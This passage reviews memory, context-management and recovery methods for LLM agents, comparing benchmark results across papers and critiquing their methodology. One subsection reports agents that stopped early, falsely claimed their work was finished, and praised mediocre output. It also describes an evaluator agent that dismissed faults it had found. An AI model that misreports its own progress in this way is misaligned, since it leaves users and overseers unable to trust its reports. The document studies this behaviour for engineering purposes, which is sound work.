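Each method ran once. When Ma and colleagues repeated their own tests with GPT-4, the success rate varied by about 20 percentage points either way on ALFWorld and 10 on Jericho and ScienceWorld, but by only 4 on PDDL and less than 1 on WebShop. If Claude Haiku 4.5 varies by similar amounts, AWM's losses of 13 points on WebShop and 28 on ScienceWorld and AdMem's 43-point gain on PDDL are probably real, but AdMem's 14-point gain on ALFWorld could be noise. The June version of *AdMem* gives the system's first-pass score on Jericho as 50% in one table and 45% in another.

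The researchers, who were promoting a rival method, ran both baselines themselves, and their ReAct score on PDDL looks low. ReAct solved 33.3% of the PDDL problems here, while GPT-4, a much older model, solved 61.7% in the original AgentBoard tests without writing any thoughts. On ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, the newer agent did slightly better than GPT-4. A better prompt for ReAct might therefore have closed part of the gap on PDDL.

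AdMem also needs more computation than a plain agent. In the worst case, it makes about three times as many model calls and takes twice as long per step, even though the critic works in parallel.

The results may not carry over to stronger models. *REM* (2026) tested the same kind of memory on five coding models, running most of them once. The three weaker models gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from a document of past experience, including 4.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the AdMem experiment. The two strongest did worse with every type of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The paper suggests that the advice displaced the reasoning of models that could have found the bug on their own.

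## Other comparisons of the methods on the same tasks

The scores in the five methods' own papers are not directly comparable because they come from different models, prompts and step limits. On ALFWorld, for example, ReAct completed 71% of games in its own paper, about 43% in the ADaPT paper, 40% in the ExpeL paper and 49% in *AdMem*. Ranked by the scores in their own papers, ReAct (71%) would roughly tie with ADaPT (71.6%) and beat ExpeL (59%), although ADaPT and ExpeL each beat the ReAct baseline in their own paper by at least 19 points.

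ReAct's score can vary as much within a single paper as between papers. In *From Coarse to Fine*, ReAct completed between 18.7% and 75.4% of the games in unfamiliar rooms, apparently depending on which model it used. The model that did best on those games did worst on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, so correcting for a model's general strength wouldn't make the scores comparable either.

Papers can also use the same method name for different procedures. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion up to 12 times on each ALFWorld game, with 30 actions per trial. *HiPlan* (2025) allowed three rounds of reflection and 50 steps. One of the tests below allowed a single retry, and another allowed none. Tests that run several methods with the same model on the same tasks are a better basis for a ranking, but researchers usually have to alter the methods to fit the test.

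### Evo-Memory

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) presents the tasks in existing datasets one after another, so that an agent can store what it learns from each. Four of the datasets are interactive (ALFWorld, BabyAI, PDDL and ScienceWorld), with the same numbers of tasks as in the AdMem experiment. The others consist of single questions, such as competition mathematics. Before each task, a program normally retrieves the four most similar entries from memory. After each task, the memory system receives the actual outcome, success or failure, rather than a model's judgement of it.

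The table gives average success rates, in percent, over the four interactive datasets. The gains reported for the paper's own method are relative to "History", the plain baseline.

| Model | History | ReAct | AWM | ExpRAG | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 27 | 23 | 51 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 32 | 30 | 46 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 22 | 34 | 43 | 50 |

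Evo-Memory introduces ExpRAG and ReMem. ExpRAG retrieves records of similar past tasks and their outcomes. ReMem also lets the agent discard unhelpful records while it works.

AWM did worse than ReAct on three of the four models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap of eight points amounts to about 25 of 396 tasks, which could just about be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception only because ReAct did so badly with it. ReAct completed 2% of ALFWorld games with that model, compared with 24% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the likely cause is a problem with the prompt or the output format. ReAct had a similar problem on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where it scored 5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below the score expected from guessing.

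The AWM scores are also odd. They are within two points of the History baseline on every model. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, AWM and two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet have identical success and progress scores in all four environments. These three systems put different text in the prompt, so their scores should differ. Either the stored text hardly influenced the agent or the table contains an error, so these results are only weak evidence that workflows hurt performance.

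These results do cast further doubt on AWM's six-problem lead over ReAct on PDDL in the AdMem experiment. Here AWM scored lower than ReAct on PDDL with three of the four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which AWM scored 60% and ReAct 75%. The 75% is also further evidence that ReAct's PDDL score in the AdMem experiment was unusually low.

### Four of the methods on GPT-4.1 mini

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares ReAct, Reflexion, ExpeL, AWM and ASI, which stores routines as tested programs. All five ran on GPT-4.1 mini, went through the tasks in the same order and had no worked examples in their prompts. One of the three benchmarks, PlanCraft, is a Minecraft crafting test in which the agent places ingredients in the right slots of a grid. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent succeeds on those by saying so.

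The researchers' own method, OCM, stores what it learns as Python code. It writes a class for each kind of object, then procedures that must use those classes. The table gives success rates in percent, and a lower average rank is better.

| Method | ScienceWorld (149 tasks) | ALFWorld (134) | PlanCraft (117) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 20.8 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 4.90 |
| Reflexion | 32.2 | 30.6 | 47.0 | 2.95 |
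| ExpeL | 30.2 | 60.1 | 36.8 | 4.15 |
| AWM | 33.6 | 37.3 | 29.9 | 4.85 |
| ASI | 26.9 | 10.5 | 40.2 | 5.15 |
| OCM | 34.8 | 41.7 | 49.6 | 1.75 |

The average rank covers ten measures, five of them from PlanCraft, and three of the ten reward using fewer steps. If the methods are ranked by completed tasks instead, ExpeL comes first. It completed about 168 of the 400 tasks, OCM 166, Reflexion 144, AWM 135 and ReAct 119.

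Rewarding short runs is questionable on PlanCraft, where an agent can save steps by giving up. The scores by difficulty imply that 20 of ReAct's 48 successes there were tasks it correctly declared impossible. It completed 28 of the 97 possible tasks, compared with 36 for Reflexion and 39 for OCM.

Of the four methods, only Reflexion got a second attempt, and the researchers did not test plain retries. If ReAct's attempts were independent, a second one would raise its score to 37% on ScienceWorld and 65% on PlanCraft, both higher than Reflexion's scores. Real retries gain less, as they did in the ADaPT experiments, but without a plain-retry control we can't tell whether the reflections helped.

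On ALFWorld, Reflexion completed only one more game than ReAct, possibly because its trials were too short. Reflexion failed 69% of games but averaged 17.2 steps. If every failed trial had run to the 50-step limit, the average would have been at least 34.7. Either another rule ended its trials early or the researchers counted its steps differently.

ExpeL had no practice stage and no retries in this comparison, so it could not compare failed and successful trials of the same task, and it could keep at most 20 rules. It still doubled ReAct's score on ALFWorld, probably because it retrieved the two most similar past tasks as examples. Examples matter a great deal on ALFWorld, and ReAct had none.

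AWM retrieved one workflow for each task, whereas Wang and colleagues put all of a website's workflows in the prompt. Retrieving only one gives the agent less irrelevant text to read, but leaves it with no alternative if the program picks the wrong workflow. AWM completed 5% of PlanCraft's medium tasks, and ReAct completed 40%. A routine for crafting one item may mislead the agent when the next item needs a different pattern in the grid.

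OCM checks that all its stored procedures still run before it accepts an update. Without this check, its PlanCraft score fell from 49.6% to 39.3%, slightly below ReAct's. This fits the finding that testing accounted for most of ASI's gain on the shopping site. However, OCM's check shows only that the code runs, not that what it describes is true.

### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a memory of general strategies rather than routines. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The items explain what worked in a successful attempt, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to avoid it. Before a new task, a program finds the most similar past task and adds its items to the prompt. The method never merges or deletes items.

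In one WebArena task, a user asked for the date of their first purchase from a shop. The agent without memory looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. The agent with ReasoningBank followed stored advice to the full order history and found the right date.

The table gives success rates in percent on 684 WebArena tasks.

| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
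|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank completed between 31 and 57 more tasks than the agent without memory, and its gains with the two Gemini models are too large to be due to chance. AWM completed between six fewer and 25 more tasks than the agent without memory, and all of these differences could be due to chance.

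The set-up probably didn't show AWM at its best. Because of technical problems, Ouyang and colleagues left out the map site, where Wang and colleagues had seen workflows build on one another. They also gave every method the same retrieval system, so the agent saw only workflows from the most similar past task. The comparison therefore tests whether strategies or workflows are more useful to store, rather than how well AWM works as designed.

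Learning from failures explains only part of ReasoningBank's gain. On the shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with memory items from successes alone and 49.7% with items from both successes and failures. Adding failures to AWM's input lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, a loss of four tasks.

ReasoningBank also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, from 54.0% to 57.4%. Ouyang and colleagues did not test AWM on this benchmark. They considered it a poor fit because fixed routines are hard to extract when the agent can type any command.

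### Growing and ready-made memories

In *Auto-Dreamer*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Reflexion, ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank in two ways. In the streaming test, the memory starts empty and grows as the agent works. In the fixed test, the agent attempts new tasks with a memory built beforehand from other trajectories. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B for the two games and on Gemini 3 Flash for WebArena. Their own system, Auto-Dreamer, uses reinforcement learning to train a model that periodically rewrites parts of the memory. The other methods don't change a model's weights.

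The table gives success rates in percent. Where there are two numbers, the streaming test comes first.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.8 / 24.5 | 28.7 / 29.6 | 44.6 |
| Reflexion | 49.2 / 46.3 | 29.6 / 31.0 | 46.4 |
| ExpeL | 33.6 / 70.1 | 28.3 / 38.1 | 50.8 |
| AWM | 32.8 / 66.9 | 30.2 / 33.6 | 52.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 31.1 / 43.8 | 30.9 / 25.0 | 49.8 |
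| Auto-Dreamer | 60.2 / 72.7 | 41.1 / 44.3 | 52.3 |

On ALFWorld, the type of test mattered more than the choice of method. In the streaming test, ExpeL gained 3 points over an agent without memory and AWM gained 2. In the fixed test, they gained 46 and 42. ExpeL's gain over an agent without memory was 19 points in its own paper and 30 in the test with GPT-4.1 mini, so no single figure describes how much it helps, even on this benchmark.

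The fixed test is hard to interpret because every method started from the same notes, written by the same model. According to the paper, methods such as Reflexion and AWM used these notes directly. If so, their scores reflect the notes more than the methods, and the two should have scored similarly. But AWM scored 20 points higher than Reflexion on ALFWorld, so the paper's description seems incomplete.

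Reflexion's lead over ExpeL and AWM in the streaming test on ALFWorld may also come from the set-up. The agent played each game only once, so Ye, Liu and colleagues let Reflexion carry its reflections over to later games of the same type. They also kept two of the original ReAct examples in Reflexion's prompt, while the agent without memory saw only the task and the current observation. Those examples could explain much of Reflexion's 18-point gain over that agent, especially since it gained less than one point on ScienceWorld.

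On 117 WebArena tasks, AWM did best of the four earlier methods and nearly matched Auto-Dreamer. It solved about nine more tasks than an agent with no memory, a difference small enough that it could be chance. ReasoningBank came slightly behind AWM, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found ReasoningBank ahead. Ye, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much scores vary between runs or with the order of tasks.

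In one of their ScienceWorld examples, a bad memory caused a loop. The agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans, and its memory contained a garbled note about focusing on an "adult and baby elephant". It tried to focus on an "adult adult elephant", which the game rejected, then tried again 16 times until it ran out of steps. With Auto-Dreamer's rewritten notes, which only advised comparing the animals' lifespans, the agent finished in three steps.

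### Task similarity and the choice of model

Memory should help more when tasks resemble one another, and some evidence supports this. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem's gain over the History baseline tended to be larger on datasets whose tasks were more similar. The correlation was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though with only about ten datasets, the second figure could be due to chance.

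Task order also affects scores. ExpRAG averaged 57% on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld when the tasks went from easy to hard, and 69% when they went from hard to easy. This 12-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods in these tests.

Retrieving more memories does not always help. On WebArena's shopping site, ReasoningBank scored 49.7% when it retrieved one past task, 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra memories add conflicting or irrelevant advice.

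The effect of a model's strength on the gain is less clear. Wei and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most, but ReMem's gain over History was 27 points on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 29 on the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping site, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on the small open model Gemma 3 12B, 10.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these models is close to the best models of late 2026, and the *REM* results for strong coding models are a reason not to assume that the gains would carry over to them.

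### Wrong verdicts and extra tokens

ReasoningBank's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly judged 72.7% of attempts on the shopping site. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges and found that success rates were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels. ReasoningBank therefore seems to work without a very accurate judge, perhaps because general advice can be sound even when the judgment it is based on is wrong.

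Plain retrieval can be more sensitive to failed attempts in memory. When Wei and colleagues stored them alongside successful ones, ExpRAG's ALFWorld score with Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59% to 25%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its ALFWorld score hardly changed, but its ScienceWorld score fell from 46% to 27%.

However, discarding failed trajectories also loses information. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems can answer questions about websites from up to 500 past trajectories, and many of the answers appear only in failed ones. It does not test any of the five methods. On the smaller version of the test, adding written notes to a simple system that retrieved parts of trajectories raised its accuracy from 42.8% to 51.0%.

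Memory also affects how many tokens an agent uses. In the ReasoningBank experiments, the agent used about 50,800 tokens per task without memory, 59,400 with AWM and 53,100 with ReasoningBank, including the tokens used to judge attempts and write memories. Dividing by the success rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives about 126,000 tokens per completed task without memory, 135,000 with AWM and 109,000 with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank had the lowest figure because it completed more tasks in fewer steps. AWM also completed more tasks than the agent without memory, but not enough to offset its extra tokens.

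### ADaPT's absence

None of these four comparisons includes ADaPT. *MetaDecomp* (2026) also omits it, although that paper is about splitting tasks and compares its method with ReAct and four others. The evidence on ADaPT therefore comes from its own paper, which compared it with Reflexion, and from later tests against ReAct and newer methods for splitting tasks. How ADaPT would do against ExpeL or AWM is unknown. A fair test would have to control the amount of computation, because ADaPT can run its executor many times on a single game, while ExpeL and AWM attempt each new game once.

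## Keeping a single run going for hours: summaries, notes and training

Most tests of the five methods end within about 50 steps, but an agent building an application may work for hours. Over that time, the record of the run outgrows the context window, and starting again would throw away everything the agent has built. ReAct keeps adding to the record until the window is full. Reflexion needs a reset, ADaPT passes only a few facts between sub-tasks, and ExpeL and AWM carry text from one task to another. None of the five has a rule for what the agent should keep from earlier in the same run.

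Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long run to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. A harness is the software that calls a model, carries out its actions and manages its context. Most of the remedies are changes to the harness.

### Accuracy falls during the run

The formula pⁿ assumes that the last step is as reliable as the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, a program gives the model one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if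 that total was wrong.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. Looking up numbers and adding them were both easy on their own. The models had trouble keeping track of the total while doing the lookups, and their accuracy per turn fell as the run went on.

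To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still lost accuracy, so length alone does some harm. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But the models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

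Models with built-in reasoning were an exception. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for solving tasks rather than for continuing text plausibly. Another is that the program deleted their earlier thoughts, so they worked out each turn afresh. A ReAct agent, by contrast, keeps its old thoughts in its context, including false ones.

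Models without reasoning did better when a program showed them only the last few turns. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but most tasks also depend on older information. Asking the model to recheck its total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

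Reasoning also lets a model do more in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. With it, and with accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, so current ones can probably do more.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning affects real agents. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs and estimated that 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which can happen for other reasons. For example, an ALFWorld agent may repeat a command because the game's reply hasn't changed.

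### What goes wrong when tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, gradually lengthened tasks and recorded how agents failed. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5 mini always completed, then added intermediate steps or joined several tasks. They also tested agents on databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. The study covers 3,132 trajectories from GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

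Success rates fell steeply once tasks passed a certain length, which differed between domains. On the robot tasks, GPT-5 mini's success rate dropped from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%.

A language model then assigned a cause to each of the 1,995 failures. The table gives the success rate in each domain and the main causes as a percentage of failures. A dash means that a cause was not among the main ones in that domain.

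| | Websites | Operating system | Databases | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 24.1 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Planning error | 74.9 | 36.7 | 79.3 | 94.9 |
| Missed or unexpected change in the environment | 11.3 | 17.3 | – | – |
| Misunderstood instruction | – | 25.9 | – | – |
| Memory limit | 6.2 | 15.1 | – | – |
| False assumption | – | – | 7.5 | – |

Planning errors were the most common cause of failure everywhere, but the category is broad enough to cover bad plans, steps in the wrong order and single wrong actions. The robot result also depends heavily on the set-up. The agent wrote its whole plan in advance and saw nothing while the arms carried it out, so almost any failure would look like bad planning.

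The researchers say in their introduction that memory failures and planning errors are the dominant causes of failure on long tasks, but their detailed figures don't support this for memory. Those figures imply that memory limits caused about 11% of all failures, and that forgotten instructions and false assumptions together caused about 3%. A chart in the main text gives a combined share of 27.5% for the three causes, almost twice the total implied by the detailed figures. The share caused by memory limits also varied widely by model, at 18.3% of failures for GPT-5 mini and 2.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Because these rates combine tasks of all lengths, they can't show whether the causes change as tasks get longer.

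The build-up of earlier errors caused only 0.1% of failures on the operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, but the labels may explain the difference. If an early mistake leads to a bad plan, a judge that looks for the most immediate cause will record a planning error. The categories are also hard to apply. Agreement between two human experts on 40 failures was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while agreement between the model and one human was 0.84.

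One example in the paper shows why a better memory might not be enough. An agent has to report the total of the latest cancelled order and browse a shop's video games. It finds the total, $365.42, and writes that it will report the amount after visiting the games page. It then keeps moving between pages until it reaches the 60-step limit, without ever reporting the total.

### Shortening the record

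Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes context engineering as choosing which tokens to give the model so that it behaves as intended. The simplest method for a long run is compaction, in which a model summarizes the record so far and the agent continues from the summary. A lighter option, described in Anthropic's developer guide, is to delete old tool results that the agent could fetch again and keep a note that it made the calls.

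A summary can leave out something that the agent needs two hours later. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an online summary of the 2025 post, includes the advice to design the summarizing prompt to capture everything relevant first, then cut what is unnecessary. The agent can also keep the five files it used most recently alongside the summary. According to separate notes, also titled *Anthropic Context Engineering*, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI makes a second model call to check its summary, while several competing products write theirs once without checking it.

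Another safeguard is to keep a complete log of the run outside the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that does this and lets the agent reread any part of the log, such as the events just before an error. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. The agent can also use the log to recover omitted details, but it still has to realize that something is missing.

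Of the five methods, ADaPT is the closest to compaction, because its controller also gives the executor a short note in place of the full record. But Prasad and colleagues decided in advance what the note would contain, such as the inventory, which works when a task has only a few facts worth keeping. With compaction, a model chooses what to keep, so compaction can handle unfamiliar tasks but can also discard the wrong information, as when a model erased most of Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes.

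Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that compaction could also help by removing old mistakes from the agent's context. But a false statement in the summary would remain, without the evidence that might have shown it to be false.

### Leaving notes for the next session

A harness can also clear the context completely and start a new session, using files to pass on what matters. Anthropic's 2025 system for writing software does this in three steps.

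1. An initializer agent turns the request into a list of features and saves it to a file.
2. A coding agent builds one feature and leaves a written record of its progress.
3. A new session starts with an empty context, reads the files and continues with the next feature.

The list is partly meant to keep the agent from stopping early. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, describes agents that tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving broken code. Later sessions sometimes saw substantial existing work and declared the project finished. A list of features lets a new session check what remains. AI Engineer (2026), which hosts a conference talk on the method, describes the list as an ordinary data file. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that a developer can build a working version of such a system in an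 evening, and that commercial products mostly add security, monitoring and crash recovery.

Like Reflexion, this method gives a fresh agent some text from an earlier attempt. Reflexion resets the environment and keeps a lesson about the failure. Here the harness clears the context but leaves the environment alone, so the next session starts with the working code and any bugs. The notes record what the agent has done and what comes next, whether or not anything went wrong.

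Agents also keep notes within a run. The coding agent Claude Code keeps a to-do list, and a Claude agent that played Pokémon kept counts of its progress over thousands of steps, along with notes on explored areas and fighting strategies. These notes serve the same purpose as the thoughts a ReAct agent uses to track its sub-goals, but they remain available after the harness clears the context. If an agent rereads its notes in a later task, they become cross-task memory like ExpeL's insights. However, ExpeL has a fixed procedure for comparing failures with successes, while an agent that keeps notes usually chooses what to write down.

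### Skill files and sub-agents

A skill file holds instructions for a particular kind of work, sometimes with code the agent can run. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill. It loads the full instructions when it needs them, and any supporting material after that. Skills continue AWM and ASI's idea of storing procedures for reuse. However, AWM normally puts every workflow for a website into the prompt, which can distract the model, while an unused skill adds only a short description. A person can also write a skill, so its quality needn't depend on a model's judgement of past attempts. But because skills load on demand, the agent may never open the one it needs.

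Some agents save context by writing a short program that makes several tool calls in a row and returns only the final result. Like ASI's functions, these programs can fail if a page changes between calls in a way the code doesn't handle.

Sub-agents save space in the main agent's context window by doing part of the work in their own. A sub-agent might use tens of thousands of tokens to search a set of documents, then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the main agent never reads the rest. Unlike ADaPT, which splits a task only after a failure, a main agent can delegate a job before trying it. Like ADaPT, sub-agents have difficulty with jobs that affect one another, as in the cooking game, because each sub-agent sees only its own part.

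The laboratory documents explain these techniques in detail but mostly don't measure how well they work. They report no controlled tests comparing, for example, agents with and without a to-do list on the same tasks, so the best evidence for most of the techniques is that developers keep using them.

### Stopping early and claiming to be finished

Anthropic's March 2026 account of building applications with long-running agents gives the clearest evidence on early stopping. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too soon as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Compaction wasn't enough to prevent this, so the harness had to clear the context and start new sessions. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so the agent could work in one continuous session with compaction and without resets.

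A fix for one model's weakness can therefore be unnecessary for the next. However, Anthropic doesn't report how often either model stopped early, and the account covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show whether the newest models have the problem.

False claims of completion lasted longer. Agents tended to praise their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Anthropic therefore had a separate agent judge the work by clicking through the running application as a user would. Before each part was built, the two agents agreed on what "done" would mean. For the level editor in a game-making program, they agreed on 27 tests.

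The separate evaluator was also unreliable at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its standards were reasonable. This was still easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

A single Claude Opus 4.5 agent built a version of the game-making program that looked complete, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness, with a planner, a builder and an evaluator, cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that worked, though it still had flaws, such as a wall that the player couldn't jump over. Each system was run only once, and the person who designed the harness judged the results, so the comparison is only an illustration of the difference.

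With Claude Opus 4.6, the builder could work for more than two hours without dividing the job into parts, and a check at the end was often enough. False completion still occurred, however. When asked for a music production program, the agent built one with an audio recording button that switched on and off but recorded nothing, and the user couldn't move clips along the timeline. The evaluator caught both faults. The run took about four hours and cost $124.

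This evaluator has the same role as Reflexion's, but it describes the fault, and the builder then repairs the existing application. A Reflexion agent has to work out for itself why it failed and then start over. The evaluator is worth the cost mainly on work the model can't yet do reliably alone.

### Training an agent to recover

Instead of improving the harness, developers can train a better model. In their survey of agent memory, Huang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach models what to keep in context, whereas earlier systems relied on hand-written rules. Training may also be why reasoning models are resistant to their own past errors.

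Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover from failures. Their method has three stages.

1. **Finding lessons.** They built 557 simulated environments modelled on real online tools, such as hotel booking. A program randomly replaced tool results with realistic errors, such as timeouts and refused permissions. Nine models attempted the tasks, and one of them then compared successes with failures on the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules.
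2. **Learning from examples.** A program returned a failed run to the moment just before its first error and gave Qwen3-8B the relevant rule. If the model then completed the task, the program deleted the rule and kept the rest as a training example. Other examples restarted the task from the beginning or included a correction from a simulated user.
3. **Practice.** The model attempted more tasks, a quarter of its attempts with injected errors, and reinforcement learning rewarded verified success. A second training signal came from the rules.

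For this second signal, a program measures how much more likely each token a in the model's output would have been if the rule had been in the context h:

Δ = log π(a | h, rule) − log π(a | h).

Training gives more weight to tokens with a high Δ, so the model learns to act as though the rule were in its prompt. After training, the prompt no longer needs the rules.

The first stage of Agent-Reflex closely resembles ExpeL. However, ExpeL puts its rules in the prompt, while Agent-Reflex uses its rules to produce correct behaviour and then trains the model on that behaviour. Agent-Reflex also discards any recovery that doesn't lead to success, whereas ExpeL adds a rule without testing it.

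The table shows scores in percent for 8B models. VitaBench tests tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, and τ²-Bench tests customer service tasks. The average covers these two and three other tests of tool use. Agent-World is a model trained in simulated environments without recovery rules.

| Model | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.2 |
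| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 | 44.7 |
| ExpeL | 7.3 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| Agent-World | 14.5 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 | 58.6 |

On VitaBench, Agent-Reflex scored more than twice as high as Reflexion and ExpeL. But both of those scored lower than Qwen3-8B, the same model without any method, so Agent-Reflex's 6.1-point gain over Qwen3-8B is a fairer measure. Dong and colleagues argue that because the model that failed also writes the reflection, nothing in the context contradicts a tool result that is plausible but wrong. A small model may also be poor at following written advice. Reflexion and ExpeL did help on τ²-Bench.

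Much of the gain comes from training in general rather than from the recovery rules. Agent-World, which had no such rules, already accounts for 13.4 of the 18.4 points that Agent-Reflex gained on average. The two models' training differed in other ways too, so the remaining five points can't be credited to the rules alone. (Another trained model in the paper, "AWM-8B", is based on Agent World Model and has nothing to do with Agent Workflow Memory.)

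The rules seem to matter more when tools or users behave unpredictably. On a test that adds such disturbances to τ²-Bench, Agent-Reflex scored 45.9%, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model. Its score fell to 41.3% without the examples that resumed just before an error, and to 43.7% without the second training signal. On the disturbed version of VitaBench, however, Agent-Reflex scored 12.3%, below the 14.2% reported for NoisyAgent, a rival that had trained on the domains used in the test.

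Even after training, the small model succeeded on only 6.0% of VitaBench tasks that combine several services, compared with 24.3% for GPT-5.2. The experiments test recovery from errors and corrections, but not work that continues over several context windows. Dong and colleagues collected the rules once, from a fixed set of environments, so if the tools change, they may have to collect new rules and train the model again, whereas someone can correct a progress file or a skill file by editing a line of text.
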